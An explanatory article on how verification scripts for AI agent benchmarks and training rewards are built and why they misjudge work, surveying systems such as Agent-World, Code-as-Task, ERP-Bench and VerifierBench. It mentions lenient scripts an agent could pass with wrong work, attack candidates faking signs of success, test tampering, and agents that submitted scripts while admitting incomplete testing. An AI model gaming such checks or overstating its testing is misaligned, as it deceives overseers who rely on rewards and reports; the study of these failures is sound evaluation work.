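    refunds_ok = (sorted((r["order"], r["amount"]) for r in new)
                  == sorted(due.items()))

    # Answer: the reported total, to within half a cent
    answer_ok = abs(answer["total"] - sum(due.values())) < 0.005

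    return orders_ok and refunds_ok and answer_ok
```

For the five orders, `due` contains 101 and 104. The script accepts their refunds in any sequence but rejects a second refund for 101 or a cancellation of 105. A complete version would also check that older refunds and the shop's other tables are unchanged.

Recomputation does not protect against the author misreading the request. If the author had written `>= 100`, the script would require an order for exactly $100 to be canceled, and would fail every agent that read "over $100" correctly.

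### How the choice of evidence can favour one route

τ²-bench offers five kinds of check, and each task uses some of them:

| Check | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Database check | The final database matches the target, as in τ-bench |
| Status assertions | Chosen conditions hold in the final state |
| Communication check | The agent's messages contain the required text |
| Action matching | Every call in the reference solution appears in the trajectory |
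| Natural-language assertions | A description of the conversation is true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" |

The telephone tasks use only status assertions. According to *A Matter of TASTE*, most τ-bench tasks leave action and communication checks out of the main score, so in practice that score depends mostly on the database check.

Action matching can misjudge the outcome. Suppose the shop has one tool that cancels a single order and another that cancels a list of orders. If the reference solution makes two single cancellations, action matching fails an agent that cancels both orders with one call, even though the database ends up the same. It also passes an agent that makes both expected calls and then wrongly cancels order 105, because the check only looks for the expected calls.

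Mao and colleagues avoid this problem by not showing the script the trajectory. They wanted to compare agents that call tools one at a time with agents that write programs to call them, and a check on the calls might have favoured one group. In 70 of their tasks, a tool fails temporarily, and the agent has to notice and try again. The script grades only the answer and, where relevant, the final state, so the failed call doesn't lower the agent's score if it recovers.

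A check meant to confirm an outcome can still favour one way of reaching it, depending on the evidence it uses. For tasks that change a site, ServiceNow's WebArena-Verified examines the network requests that the agent's browser sends. To confirm that an agent has created a post on Postmill, the benchmark's discussion forum, it may check for the request that submits the form and for the site's response. An agent that clicks through the page generates this request automatically.

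Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, tested an agent that writes a program to call a prepared set of website functions. The agent can create the post on the forum without sending the expected request from the benchmark's browser, and the verifier then does not recognise the post. Chow and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the verifier, since the agent has done what the task asked.

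They regraded the tasks by outcome. They returned to the original WebArena checks where those tested the text of the reply or the state of the site. Some tasks required the browser to end on a particular page, which their agent did not need to open. For these, they found information that appears only on that page and required the agent to report it. They also removed 42 tasks that were ambiguous or impossible and 31 that involved more than one site, which left 581.

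Each agent then received credit if it satisfied any check that applied to its way of working. The "either may hold" rule suits this case because the checks are different evidence of the same result. Browser agents could also pass through the network check, which gave them an extra way to succeed. The program-writing agent still completed about 78% of the tasks on average over three models, compared with about 55% for an agent that used only the browser. This gap does not measure the effect of the interface alone, because Chow and colleagues designed both the agent and the regrading, and their agent had detailed documentation of the sites' functions.

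A script cannot grade every task by checking the database. Chow and colleagues also excluded tasks that ask the agent to draft a message without submitting the form. An unsubmitted draft exists only in the agent's browser, so the site's database has no row for it.

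## How a language model writes the verification script

People can write verification scripts for a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, but training an agent can take thousands of tasks. *Agent-World*, for instance, uses 5,000 generated examples for reinforcement learning alone. Developers therefore have a language model write the scripts, and usually the tasks as well.

### From a task to a script in Agent-World

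*Agent-World* generates its tasks in 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools between them. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, writes the tasks and the code that goes with them. When a task is a simple chain of tool calls, an LLM judge grades it against a list of criteria. Only programmatic tasks, which need conditions, loops or totals, get a verification script. The process has four steps:

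1. **Write the task.** The model reads descriptions of the tools and the database and writes a request. The request must not reveal details of either.
2. **Solve it with a program.** The model writes a Python program that calls the tools and works out the answer. The program runs in a sandbox, which is an isolated place to run code. If it crashes, the model reads the error message and repairs the program. Once it runs, its output becomes the reference answer, a*.
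3. **Write the script.** A model receives the request, the program and the reference answer, and writes a script V_code(a, a*), where a is the answer of the agent under test. An agent then debugs the script in the sandbox.
4. **Try the task.** An agent attempts the task five times. The task stays in the collection if the script passes at least two of the attempts.

For the March orders, the program in step 2 would go through the five orders, cancel and refund 101 and 104, and output $300.50. The repair loop responds to crashes, so it would miss a program that runs but gives the wrong answer. If the model omits the date condition, the program also cancels order 105 and outputs $610.50, which becomes the reference answer. The model in step 3 can compare the program with the request and might detect the mistake, but it is asked to write a script that fits the reference answer. Step 4 would discard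 the task if the agent interpreted the request correctly and failed every time, but would keep it if the agent made the same mistake twice.

The tools can introduce errors too. A coding agent writes each tool and a set of tests for it, and *Agent-World* keeps the tool if it passes more than half of them. A tool that miscalculates in some cases can therefore be kept, and the reference program will use its results.

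GPT-OSS-120B is not a strong agent. *Agent-World* reports that it passes 4.7% of MCPMark tasks and 55.0% of τ²-bench tasks. These scores make it more important to measure how often its verification scripts are wrong. They do not show that the scripts are bad, because writing a program with the tool descriptions at hand is different from completing a task call by call.

*Agent-World* also makes the tasks harder. It instructs the model to use more tools, add conditional branches and combine several databases, and it rewrites the request to remove any direct reference to the tools. If the rewritten request omits a condition, a script written for the original will still enforce it.

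#### The reward rule

In training, the script's verdict is the reward. For a programmatic task x and an agent's output y, which consists of the trajectory and the final answer, the rule is:

r(x, y) = 1 if the script for x passes y, and 0 otherwise

The agent also scores either 1 or 0 on the simpler chain tasks. It gets 1 only if the LLM judge finds that it met every criterion on the list.

*Agent-World* is inconsistent about what the script checks. It says the script tests whether the answer and the database state together satisfy all of the task's constraints when it explains how the model writes the script, but when it describes the reward, it says the script verifies "either the predicted answer or the resulting database state". The notation V_code(a, a*) fits neither description well because it lists two answers and no database, although a script could open the database files itself.

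The difference matters for a task like the March orders, where a script that accepted either a correct answer or a correct database state would reward an agent that reported $300.50 without cancelling anything. A more charitable reading is that each script checks what its task requires, which is the answer for a question and the database for a change. Many tasks may need only an answer check. *Agent-World* describes six example environments in detail, and in five of them the tools can only read data. The sixth is a hotel service with one tool that writes a booking.

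The paper does not include a script, though one would settle the question. Its three case studies cover a customer's return, a check on a reported Slack message and a ranking of cities, and each has criteria in plain English. Two of the criteria for the return are that the order's status must become "return requested" and that the returned items must exactly match the customer's choice. A script could easily test both against the database.

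The paper also doesn't report how often its scripts accept incorrect work or reject correct work. It reports that Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, a strong model from ByteDance, solved most of the generated tasks only once in ten attempts. The paper treats this as evidence that the tasks are hard, but scripts that reject correct work would produce the same result.

### Code-as-Task: a script with its own test cases

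Zhou and colleagues print several complete scripts, including faulty ones. In their system, an agent called the challenger explores the environment before it writes anything. For the retail tasks, its prompt assigns it a customer and tells it to look up that customer's account and orders, and not to invent order numbers or other details. It then produces a task in a format called Code-as-Task, which has four parts:

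- an instruction, which says what the customer wants
- a verification function, which is the script
- an example solution, which is a series of tool calls that should pass
- three failure cases, which are tool calls that should fail.

In one printed task, a customer wants to return a skateboard and get a refund through PayPal. The verification function looks up the order and checks that the first item marked for return is the skateboard and that the refund goes to the right PayPal account. It does not count the returned items, so it could pass an agent that also returned something else. The sample functions in the challenger's prompt do count the returned items.

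The failure cases are near-misses. In a sample task about changing a flight, one case cancels the reservation instead, and another changes the flight but uses the wrong payment method.

The March orders would look like this in the same format:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Cancel every unshipped March order over $100 and tell me the total refund." |
| Verification function | a script such as the one in the next subsection |
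| Example solution | cancel and refund 101 and 104, then report $300.50 |
| Failure case 1 | the same, but without the refund for 101 |
| Failure case 2 | also cancel and refund 105, then report $610.50 |
| Failure case 3 | change nothing and report $300.50 |

Software resets the database and runs three tests. All the code must run, the example solution must pass the verification function, and every failure case must fail it. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the challenger, which revises the task.

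When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, wrote retail tasks, 47.7% had a verification function that ran. That share fell to 9.5% when the example solution also had to pass, and to 5.2% when the failure cases also had to fail.

To see what each test contributes, one of the researchers read 50 runs for each version of the format and judged whether the reward was right. Requiring a working example solution removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that does not exist. But it also increased false passes, because a script that accepts almost anything will accept the example solution too. Lenient scripts were uncommon among the tasks the model wrote, but made up a larger share of those that survived. One lenient script, for a customer who wanted to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, checked only that the order's status was "pending (item modified)", so an agent could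 pass by exchanging the wrong item.

The failure cases fixed this, and the researcher found no false passes in the 50 runs with the full format. With so few runs, the true false-pass rate could be as high as about 6%. The runs also came from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak agent, and a stronger one might find gaps that it missed.

Many runs still got a reward of 0 because of a fault in the task, usually an instruction that left out something the agent needed. In one example, the customer asks to return a thermostat and gives the item number, but the instruction contains no name, email address or order number, so the agent cannot find the account. The tests do not detect this because they never use the instruction, and the example solution is code that already contains the order number. The researchers also remove order numbers from the retail instructions after generation, so that the agent has to identify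 the customer first, and the tests would not detect it if this edit made an instruction unusable.

When Llama-3.1-8B was the challenger, filtering also changed the mix of tasks. The remaining tasks were more alike in solution length than the full set. The mix hardly changed with the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

Code-as-Task still uses string matching for some tasks. For calculation and web-browsing tasks, Zhou and colleagues tell the challenger to choose a question whose answer is a single number or string, and the verification function compares the agent's answer with the expected one.

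### A script for the March orders, line by line

The earlier script for the March orders used the database to work out which orders to cancel. A model that has a reference solution can write a simpler script, because the solution already contains the result. The version below takes the order numbers and amounts from the solution, and its comments quote the parts of the request that justify each check. It makes the same assumptions about the agent's reply and the snapshots as the earlier script.

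```python
def verify(before, after, answer):
    old, new = before["orders"], after["orders"]
    issued = sorted((r["order"], r["amount"])
                    for k, r in after["refunds"].items()
                    if k not in before["refunds"])
    return all([
        abs(answer["total"] - 300.50) < 0.005,     # 1 "tell me the total refund"
        new[101]["status"] == "cancelled",         # 2 "Cancel every ..."
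        new[104]["status"] == "cancelled",         # 3 "Cancel every ..."
        issued == [(101, 140.00), (104, 160.50)],  # 4 "refund"
        new[102] == old[102],                      # 5 "unshipped"
        new[103] == old[103],                      # 6 "over $100"
        new[105] == old[105],                      # 7 "March"
    ])
```

The lines above `return` only collect evidence: the orders before and after the run, and the refunds that the run added. The seven numbered checks are the requirements, and each one depends on a decision that the request leaves to the script's author:

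| Check | Words in the request | What the author has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "tell me the total refund" | how much rounding to allow |
| 2 and 3 | "Cancel every unshipped March order over $100" | which orders meet all three conditions, and how the shop records a cancellation |
| 4 | "refund" | whether the agent has to issue the refunds or only report them |
| 5 | "unshipped" | whether order 102 must stay exactly as it was |
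| 6 | "over $100" | the same for order 103 |
| 7 | "March" | the same for order 105 |

Check 4 has the weakest support, because the owner asks the agent to cancel orders and report the total refund but never explicitly asks it to issue the refunds. Unless the shop's cancellation tool issues them automatically, an agent could reasonably cancel both orders, report that the shop owes $300.50, and leave the payments to the owner. The script would fail that agent. The best remedy is to change the request to "Cancel and refund every unshipped March order over $100", because editing the script can't make the original wording clearer.

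Checks 5 to 7 are also stricter than the words beside them. The word "March" rules out cancelling order 105, but the check would fail an agent that only added a note to the order. Most owners would probably accept this, since they did not ask for notes.

The script also checks only the five orders it names, so it would miss a sixth order created by the agent. The earlier script would have caught this because it compared the whole table of orders.

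The script passes the Code-as-Task tests. The example solution passes all seven checks. Failure case 1 fails check 4, failure case 2 fails checks 1, 4 and 7, and failure case 3 fails checks 2, 3 and 4. But because all three fail check 4, a script with only that check would also pass the tests. That script would accept an agent that issued the two refunds but never cancelled the orders. To show that a check works, a failure case has to get everything right except what that check covers.

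### Where the script gets its standard of correctness

The numbers in this script are right only because the reference solution is right. Other systems get their standard of correctness from other sources, and each source allows different mistakes. The table gives an invented example for each source, using the March orders.

| Source of the standard | What it supplies | A mistake that could get through |
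|---|---|---|
| A reference solution | orders 101 and 104, and the total of $300.50 | the solution ignores the month, so the script requires agents to cancel 105 |
| A shared specification | the rule "March, pending, over $100" | the specification omits the shop's rule that staff cannot cancel packed orders |
| Reusable inspectors | functions that return an order's status or list new refunds | the refund function misses refunds paid as store credit |
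| A separate evaluator with a fixed instruction | a second reading of the request | the evaluator treats a packed order as shipped, though the owner does not |
| The task alone | the request and the initial database | the script looks for the status "refunded", which the shop never uses |

A reference solution shows that the task is possible and gives the script's author actual values to check. Its main weakness is that errors in the solution can carry over into the script. This is especially likely when one model writes both, as in *Agent-World* and Code-as-Task, because a model that misreads the request once may do so again. The script can also copy accidental features of the solution, such as the order of the refunds.

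#### One specification for the request and the check

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) addresses a related problem called artifact drift. A task consists of an instruction, an initial environment, a reference solution and a verifier. When developers create these parts separately, the parts can describe slightly different tasks. For example, the instruction might say "over $100" while the solution and the verifier include an order for exactly $100. Testing may reveal the mismatch later, but *Anchor* tries to prevent it by producing all four parts from one source.

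That source is a constraint program, which is a formal description of a decision problem. It lists the decisions to make, the rules they must satisfy, and usually a quantity to minimise or maximise, such as the amount spent. An expert in the business describes the work, and an engineer writes the program. Software then fills in particular customers, prices, stock levels and deadlines, which together form a parameter setting θ. A solver searches for the best solution and rejects the setting if none exists. From the solved program, fixed code generates the complete task:

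(I_θ, E_θ, x*_θ, V_θ)

Here, a language model only compares the instruction, the initial environment, the solver's solution and the verifier, and flags any disagreement among them. It does not write the verification script.

Rana and Ivanov used this method to build ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used business software package. Ten practitioners spent about 40 hours in total on interviews and reviews, which produced 29 types of task. The software then generated the 300 tasks in about 11 minutes, after discarding 732 parameter settings. The verifiers average about 56 checks for an easy task and 123 for a hard one.

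One of the easy tasks shows how the verifier can accept solutions that differ from the stored one. Four customers have ordered 4, 7, 12 and 9 sound-absorbing panels, or 32 in total, and the warehouse holds 27. All the orders are due within six to eight days. The profit margin on newly bought panels has to be at least 28.7% of the selling price, which is $442.85. Only two of the four suppliers can deliver in time:

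| Supplier | Delivery | Minimum order | Price | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 3 days | 3 panels | $380.63 | (442.85 − 380.63) / 442.85 = 14.0% |
| Priority | 6 days | 11 panels | $278.72 | (442.85 − 278.72) / 442.85 = 37.1% |

Buying only the five missing panels from the express supplier would break the margin rule. The solver's solution buys 11 from the priority supplier and uses them for the two smallest orders. An agent could buy the same 11 panels but fill the 9-panel order and put the other two towards the 12-panel order. A script that compared the agent's plan with the stored one would reject this allocation. The ERP-Bench verifier instead accepts any final state that satisfies the rules and is as good as the solver's best result.

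A shared specification can still be wrong. Rana and Ivanov note that the constraint program can omit a business rule, the generated instruction can express a rule unclearly, and the business software may have default settings that the program does not account for. On all 300 tasks, the solver's solution received full marks and an agent that did nothing received zero, which is good evidence that the four parts agree with one another. These results cannot reveal a rule missing from the constraint program, because all four parts would lack it. One mistake can therefore affect every task of the same type, though correcting it once can fix them all.

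The method also limits developers to tasks with explicit rules and a result that the software records, so it doesn't suit negotiation or persuasion. ERP-Bench instructions spell out more of the rules than a manager's request normally would.

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *PhoneWorld*, apply a similar idea to phone apps. They built 34 imitation Android apps, each based on screenshots and recorded use of a real one. Each app has fixed content, such as a list of restaurants, and a database for whatever the user changes, such as a shopping cart. Three sources determine what a task can ask for:

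- The fixed content determines which items and answers exist.
- The specifications of the app's pages determine what an agent can do.
- The structure of the database determines which results a check can detect.

A generator uses all three to write the request and its check together. In one task, the agent has to search for "Project Group" in a messaging app and mark it as a favourite. The check is a short database rule, rather than a full program, that looks for group number 4 in the table of favourites. Because the request and the rule come from the same data, the group is certain to exist and to have the number in the rule. As printed, though, the rule only confirms that the right group is there, so an agent that also marked other groups would pass.

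Liu and colleagues generated 7,936 tasks in this way and selected 120 for a benchmark. Of these, 71 check the database and 49 check the agent's answer.

In this system, the specification can also be wrong about the real app. Liu and colleagues compared four of the imitation apps with the originals, weighting each page by how often people visited it in the recordings. Pages that the agent could at least open and use made up 92.4% of visits, but pages whose main function also changed the app's state as expected made up only 73.0%. A check can therefore be correct for the imitation app even where the real one behaves differently.

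A further system, MobileWeave, likewise derives the instruction and the check from a common source.

#### Reusable inspectors

Many scripts need the same basic facts, such as the status of an order or the contents of a spreadsheet cell. A developer can write the code that retrieves these facts once for each application, and every script can then call it. OpenComputer does this with reusable inspectors for each application. The model's scripts no longer have to handle how the application stores its data, which removes one common source of mistakes. The functions that Wang and colleagues use to find new database rows serve a similar purpose.

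An inspector reports what happened, but not what should have happened. For the March orders, it can report that order 103 is still pending, but the script's author has to work out from "over $100" that this is correct. Inspectors therefore need to be combined with one of the other sources. Also, if a shared inspector makes an error, such as leaving store credit out of a list of refunds, every script that calls it will make the same error.

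The risk grows when a script checks the agent's work with the agent's own tools. The retail scripts that Zhou and colleagues print look up orders with `get_order_details`, which the agent can also call. If that tool returned the wrong status, both the agent and the script would receive it, and the script could confirm a change that never happened. A script that reads the database directly avoids this problem, but its author has to understand how the database is organised.

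#### A separate evaluator

When one model writes both the request and the script, it can make them agree by changing either one. For example, if the script checks only for cancellations, the model could drop the refund from the request. The two would then match, but the task would be easier than intended. OS-Helix freezes the request and gives it to a separate evaluator agent, which has to write a script that fits it.

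A second reader can also expose ambiguity. Suppose the task's author thinks the agent must issue the refunds, but the evaluator thinks reporting the total is enough. The reference solution will pass the evaluator's script, so running it won't reveal the disagreement. But a run that only reports the total will also pass, and the author would count that run as a failure. A single author might never test such a run.

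This gives up some of the protection that *Anchor* offers. Two separate readings can diverge, and somebody then has to decide which one is right. The benefit also depends on how independent the readings are, since an evaluator that uses the same model as the task's author may misread the request in the same way. Freezing the instruction cannot help if it was already incomplete, as in the thermostat task.

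#### The task alone

A model can also write the script from just the request and the initial database. It then has no reference solution to copy errors from, and no particular route to favour. But there is also no evidence that the task is possible, and the model has to guess how the environment will record success. For the March orders, it would have to predict whether the shop marks a cancelled order "cancelled" or "void", and whether a refund appears as a new row or as a change to the order.

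The simplest version that Zhou and colleagues tested comes close to this. The challenger could explore the environment, but wrote only an instruction and a verification function. More than half of the functions did not run. One that did run, printed in the paper, looks for an order that does not exist, so no agent could pass. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, and current models write working code far more reliably. But code that runs can still check for the wrong order, and the script's author has no simple way to find out without a solution to test it on.

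## Why scripts reject correct work

VerifierBench measures how well agents write verification scripts from the task alone. The agent writing the script gets the same instruction and environment as an agent doing the task, plus a description of the input its script will receive. It does not get a reference solution or the official verifier. It can explore the environment and test its draft script on candidates it makes up. Yin and colleagues then run the submitted script on candidates the agent has never seen.

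The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks and are what remained of 267 after an audit of the official verifiers. They have 4,993 hidden candidates between them:

| Candidates | Right verdict | Number | What they contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | pass | 222 | one for each task |
| Valid variants | pass | 1,344 | 840 change only the presentation, and 504 use another implementation or route |
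| Ordinary errors | fail | 2,629 | no-ops, unfinished work, near-misses and solutions that break something else |
| Attacks | fail | 798 | attempts to fool the script, for example with a false sign of success |

The score is TPR + TNR − 100, so a script can gain points only by telling correct candidates from wrong ones.

### More false failures than false passes

Yin and colleagues tested 19 models in Pi, an open-source harness. The table shows six of them, including those with the highest and lowest values in each column. Because of rounding, some scores differ by 0.1 from the sum of the rates.

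| Model | TPR | TNR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All 19 models have a lower TPR than TNR. Even the scripts by GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring model, reject about a third of the correct candidates. Crashes cause few of these errors. In 545 of the 554 cases where GPT-6 Astra's scripts did not pass a correct candidate, the script ran and returned a fail. Each model wrote only one script per task, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

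The rates vary much more between types of task. These are averages over the 19 models:

| Task type | What the script judges | Tasks | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call | the functions the candidate calls and their arguments | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| State | a record of the candidate's actions, or the code it ran | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Code | a proposed change to a software project | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

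On tool-call tasks, eight of the models have a higher TPR than TNR, but on state tasks, no model reaches a TPR of 50%. The state tasks are the closest to the March orders, and include retail and banking tasks from τ²-bench. But a script for a state task does not receive the database before and after the run. It has to replay the candidate's actions in the environment to obtain the final state, and the replay can go wrong. A script that receives both snapshots may therefore do better than these figures suggest.

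Scores also depend on the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 54.0 in Pi, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex and 52.9 in Pi. Zhang and colleagues found similar variation when they had one model, GLM-5.2, write scripts for τ²-bench in seven harnesses. Agreement with the official verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and was only 0.24 in Pi. The exact rates on VerifierBench therefore depend on the setup, but TPR was lower than TNR in all 36 combinations of model and harness that Yin and colleagues tried.

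### Scripts that reject every candidate

GPT-6 Astra's scripts rejected almost a third of the reference solutions. They passed 69% of these, 68% of the variants that changed only the presentation, and 57% of those that took another route. An unusual route therefore made rejection more likely, but accepting the reference solution and rejecting unusual variants was not the main pattern.

Most false failures come from what Yin and colleagues call "all-reject" scripts, which fail every candidate for their task, correct or wrong. In the detailed records of nine models, these scripts cause between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false failures. In a separate batch of 222 scripts by GPT-6 Astra, 75 were all-reject, and they produced 551 of the 587 false failures.

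A script that rejects every candidate can easily be mistaken for a strict one. It rejects every no-op, near-miss and attack, so its TNR is 100%. It also passes the common test of running a script on the untouched initial state, where the right verdict is a fail. A developer can expose the problem only by running the script on a correct candidate. For the March orders, a script that looked for the status "void" in a shop that uses "cancelled" would reject every candidate, including the correct ones.

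All-reject scripts also distort the averages, making a whole batch look too strict. The GPT-6 Astra batch had a TPR of 64.0% and a TNR of 95.0%. These figures imply that, without the 75 all-reject scripts, the other 147 had a TPR of about 97% and a TNR of about 92%. Removing scripts that failed everything is bound to raise the TPR and lower the TNR, but the size of the change suggests that GPT-6 Astra wrote two quite different groups of scripts. About a third were useless, at least on these candidates, and the rest seldom rejected correct work and were slightly more likely to pass wrong work.

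"All-reject" describes only a script's verdicts on the hidden candidates, so an all-reject script could still pass other solutions. Many of the correct candidates for a task are variations on one reference solution and share its features. A script that wrongly forbids one of those features rejects all of these candidates, but it might accept a correct solution that lacks the feature.

### Checks that the task does not require

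To find out why scripts reject correct candidates, Yin and colleagues read the code of selected scripts written by GPT-6 Astra. In 16 scripts for 12 tasks, they traced 119 false failures to an "unjustified check", a condition that rules out solutions allowed by the instruction, the tool definitions and the rules of the environment. Because they chose these scripts to explain failures, the cases show how such errors arise but not how common each kind is.

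The March orders can illustrate an unjustified check. Suppose orders 101 and 104 belong to the same customer, and the shop allows one refund to cover several orders. Each refund record lists the orders it covers. An agent cancels both orders, issues a single refund of $300.50 and reports that total. The script, however, expects a separate record for each order:

```python
issued == [([101], 140.00), ([104], 160.50)]
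```

The agent's run produces `[([101, 104], 300.50)]`, so the script fails it. The customer has received the right amount, and nothing in the owner's request calls for separate refunds. A better check uses the new refund records, `refunds`, and the orders as they were before the run, `old`:

```python
(sorted(n for r in refunds for n in r["orders"]) == [101, 104]
 and all(r["amount"] == sum(old[n]["amount"] for n in r["orders"])
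         for r in refunds))
```

The first line checks that the refunds cover orders 101 and 104 once each. The rest checks that every refund is for the right amount. This version accepts one combined refund or two separate ones, and still rejects a missing, duplicate or incorrect refund. A simpler check that the refunds add up to $300.50 would pass an agent that refunded the whole amount against order 101.

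#### A list of permitted tools

In banking task 044 from τ²-bench, the agent has to submit a customer's card application and record a closure reason. GPT-6 Astra, working in Claude Code, wrote a script that used an allowlist of tools the agent may use to catch unrelated changes. But the list omitted `get_user_dispute_history_7291`, a permitted tool that looks up past disputes and changes nothing. The script labelled this lookup an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" and rejected all nine correct candidates because of it. A script for task 045 omitted the same tool and also rejected all nine correct candidates.

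Comparing the database before and after a run would catch unrelated changes without restricting what the agent can look up. An allowlist works only if its author thinks of every harmless tool that a correct run might use.

In three other banking tasks, the simulated customer can also make certain tool calls when the agent authorises them, and the scripts mishandled these calls. One script accepted calls only from the agent, another explicitly rejected the customer's calls, and the third had no code to handle them. Together they rejected 27 correct candidates.

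#### A list of keywords

In retail task 34, a customer wants to remove three office items from an order and keep the hiking gear. If the shop cannot cancel part of an order, the agent should change the delivery address instead. The script identifies the order by checking that it contains three office items, which it detects by keywords such as "keyboard", "chair" and "headset".

The order contains a mechanical keyboard, an office chair and headphones. Because "headphones" is not on the script's keyword list, the script counts only two office items, treats the order as the wrong one, and rejects all nine correct candidates. A second script for the task and one for retail task 33 had the same gap. The script's author could have read the order in the environment and identified it by its number instead of by keywords.

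#### A single accepted format

Another task asks the agent to cancel five restaurant reservations. The script receives each candidate's tool calls both as structured data and as the agent's raw text. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, wrote a script that checks the structured data but also requires the raw text to be valid JSON, a rule the task doesn't have. This script rejected all seven correct candidates because their raw text looks like Python function calls. The script that the same model wrote in Pi used the structured data when it was available and passed all seven. Both scripts rejected all 20 wrong candidates.

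A script can also reject a correct request because it omits an optional setting. In a task on comparing DNA sequences, the tool's definition says that the optional setting `mutation_type` defaults to "insertion". Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a script that reads a missing setting as empty text and compares that text with "insertion", so it fails agents that correctly rely on the default. The script failed four correct candidates for this reason but passed the five that spelled out the default, so it was not all-reject.

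#### A fixed place for a code change

Code tasks have a similar problem with files. One task asks for a fix to a fault in the database queries of Django, a Python web framework. GPT-6 Astra's script in Pi rejects any patch (a proposed change to the code) that edits a file named `__init__.py`, to stop agents from tampering with the tests. But Django also keeps ordinary code in files with that name, and the reference patch edits one. The script rejected all four correct patches before running any code.

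In Claude Code, the same model wrote a script that protects the test files directly, allows changes to ordinary source files, and checks how the patched code behaves. It passed all four correct patches and, like the Pi script, rejected all ten wrong ones.

A single mistaken condition in the Django script is enough to reject a correct patch, because a script passes a candidate only if it meets every condition. The four correct patches are the reference patch and superficial variations on it, all editing the same file, so they do not represent four independent fixes. The mistaken condition would not reject a correct repair that a real agent made elsewhere in Django.

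### Why self-tests miss these mistakes

Many agents tested their scripts before submitting them. In 8 of the 16 scripts whose errors Yin and colleagues traced to unjustified checks, the correct examples used in self-tests passed only because they already satisfied the unjustified check. Yin and colleagues call this "confirmatory self-testing".

The Django agent's correct example edited `query.py`, which its script allowed. The agent fixed several technical faults until the correct example passed and the wrong ones failed, but it never tried a correct patch that edited an `__init__.py` file. Similarly, every insertion request in the DNA agent's correct examples stated the default setting, so the agent never tried a correct request that left it out. More tests of the same sort would not have helped either agent.

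Testing a script on incorrect work cannot expose a check that the task doesn't justify. Suppose a script for the March orders requires separate refunds, although the task also allows a combined one. If a test run issues one combined refund that wrongly includes order 105, the script correctly fails it, so the developer has no reason to notice that the script would also fail a correct combined refund. To expose the unjustified check, a test has to change something that the task leaves open, such as the number of refund records, and keep everything else correct.

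The agents that wrote the other eight scripts, the banking and retail scripts above, never saw a correct example pass. They tried to run one and acknowledged in their final messages that this part of the testing was incomplete, but they submitted the scripts anyway. The scripts then rejected all 72 correct candidates they graded. Each time, the script rejected the candidate because of an early check on the recorded calls and ran nothing in the environment.

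Limited testing contributed to the false failures. In the GPT-6 Astra batch, the agent could run code in the environment 20 times per task, for exploration and self-tests combined. With low reasoning effort in Pi, the agent exceeded the limit on four of the 127 state and code tasks. With high effort, it exceeded the limit on 77. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks, it did so before writing a first draft of the script. High effort raised the overall score only from 59.0 to 59.5 and lowered the score on state tasks by 5.4 points. The scripts had a separate allowance during grading, so the limit did not cause the false failures directly, but it left the agent unable to find its mistakes.

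In retail task 49, a customer ordered the wrong earbud, and the agent has to exchange it for the cheapest other earbud in the same order with the requested water resistance. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two scripts for this task. In Claude Code, the model carried out the correct exchange in the environment, saved the resulting state, and built the script around it. In Pi, where its commands failed, it wrote down the steps it expected a correct exchange to take but never ran them. Both scripts rejected the eight wrong candidates, but the first passed all nine correct ones while the second rejected them all.

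A script can pass its self-tests and still reject correct work. For the restaurant reservations, the script that required JSON passed because the correct example in its self-tests contained only the structured data, which did not trigger the faulty check. The other script graded all 27 candidates correctly, even though its self-test never ran.

### Missing policies and guessed answers

A necessary check may contain the wrong value because the script's author lacks a fact. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the airline tasks in τ²-bench. A customer, Mia Kim, wants to book a basic-economy flight and use her full free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gives silver members like her one free bag. The agent serving her has this policy, but the agent writing the script does not.

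GLM-5.2, working in Claude Code, looked in the database for the bag allowance for basic economy. None of the existing basic-economy bookings included a bag, so it concluded that the allowance was zero, but the bookings recorded only what travellers had chosen and not the airline's rule. The model then wrote a script that required zero bags, which rejected a correct booking with one bag. When Zhang and colleagues supplied a library of rules taken from other tasks, the model inferred the right allowance.

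A script can also reject correct work when the model writing it cannot solve the task and guesses the answer. One Terminal-Bench task provides 11 protein sequences with certain positions marked and asks which positions should be marked in six others. The official test accepts only the exact answer. Qwen3.7 Plus fitted a rule to the 11 examples and wrote a script that required answers to match the rule's predictions. Gemini 3.5 Flash put a guessed answer in its script. Both guesses were wrong, so both scripts rejected the reference solution, the only correct candidate. Given the guidance in Veritas for writing verifiers, the same two models wrote scripts that checked the format and a basic chemical property of each position. Those scripts accepted the reference solution, but they would also accept a wrong answer that passed both checks.

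False failures remained common on Terminal-Bench, even with Veritas. Over 33 tasks, its scripts accepted 45% of the reference solutions. The seven ordinary harnesses accepted between 30% and 42%, though some of them often produced no working script, which counts as an error here. Veritas rejected or failed to judge 18 of the 33 reference solutions. Only seven of all 189 candidates went without a verdict, so it rejected at least 11 of those 18. The same scripts correctly failed 97% of the no-ops and 89% of the damaged or incomplete solutions.

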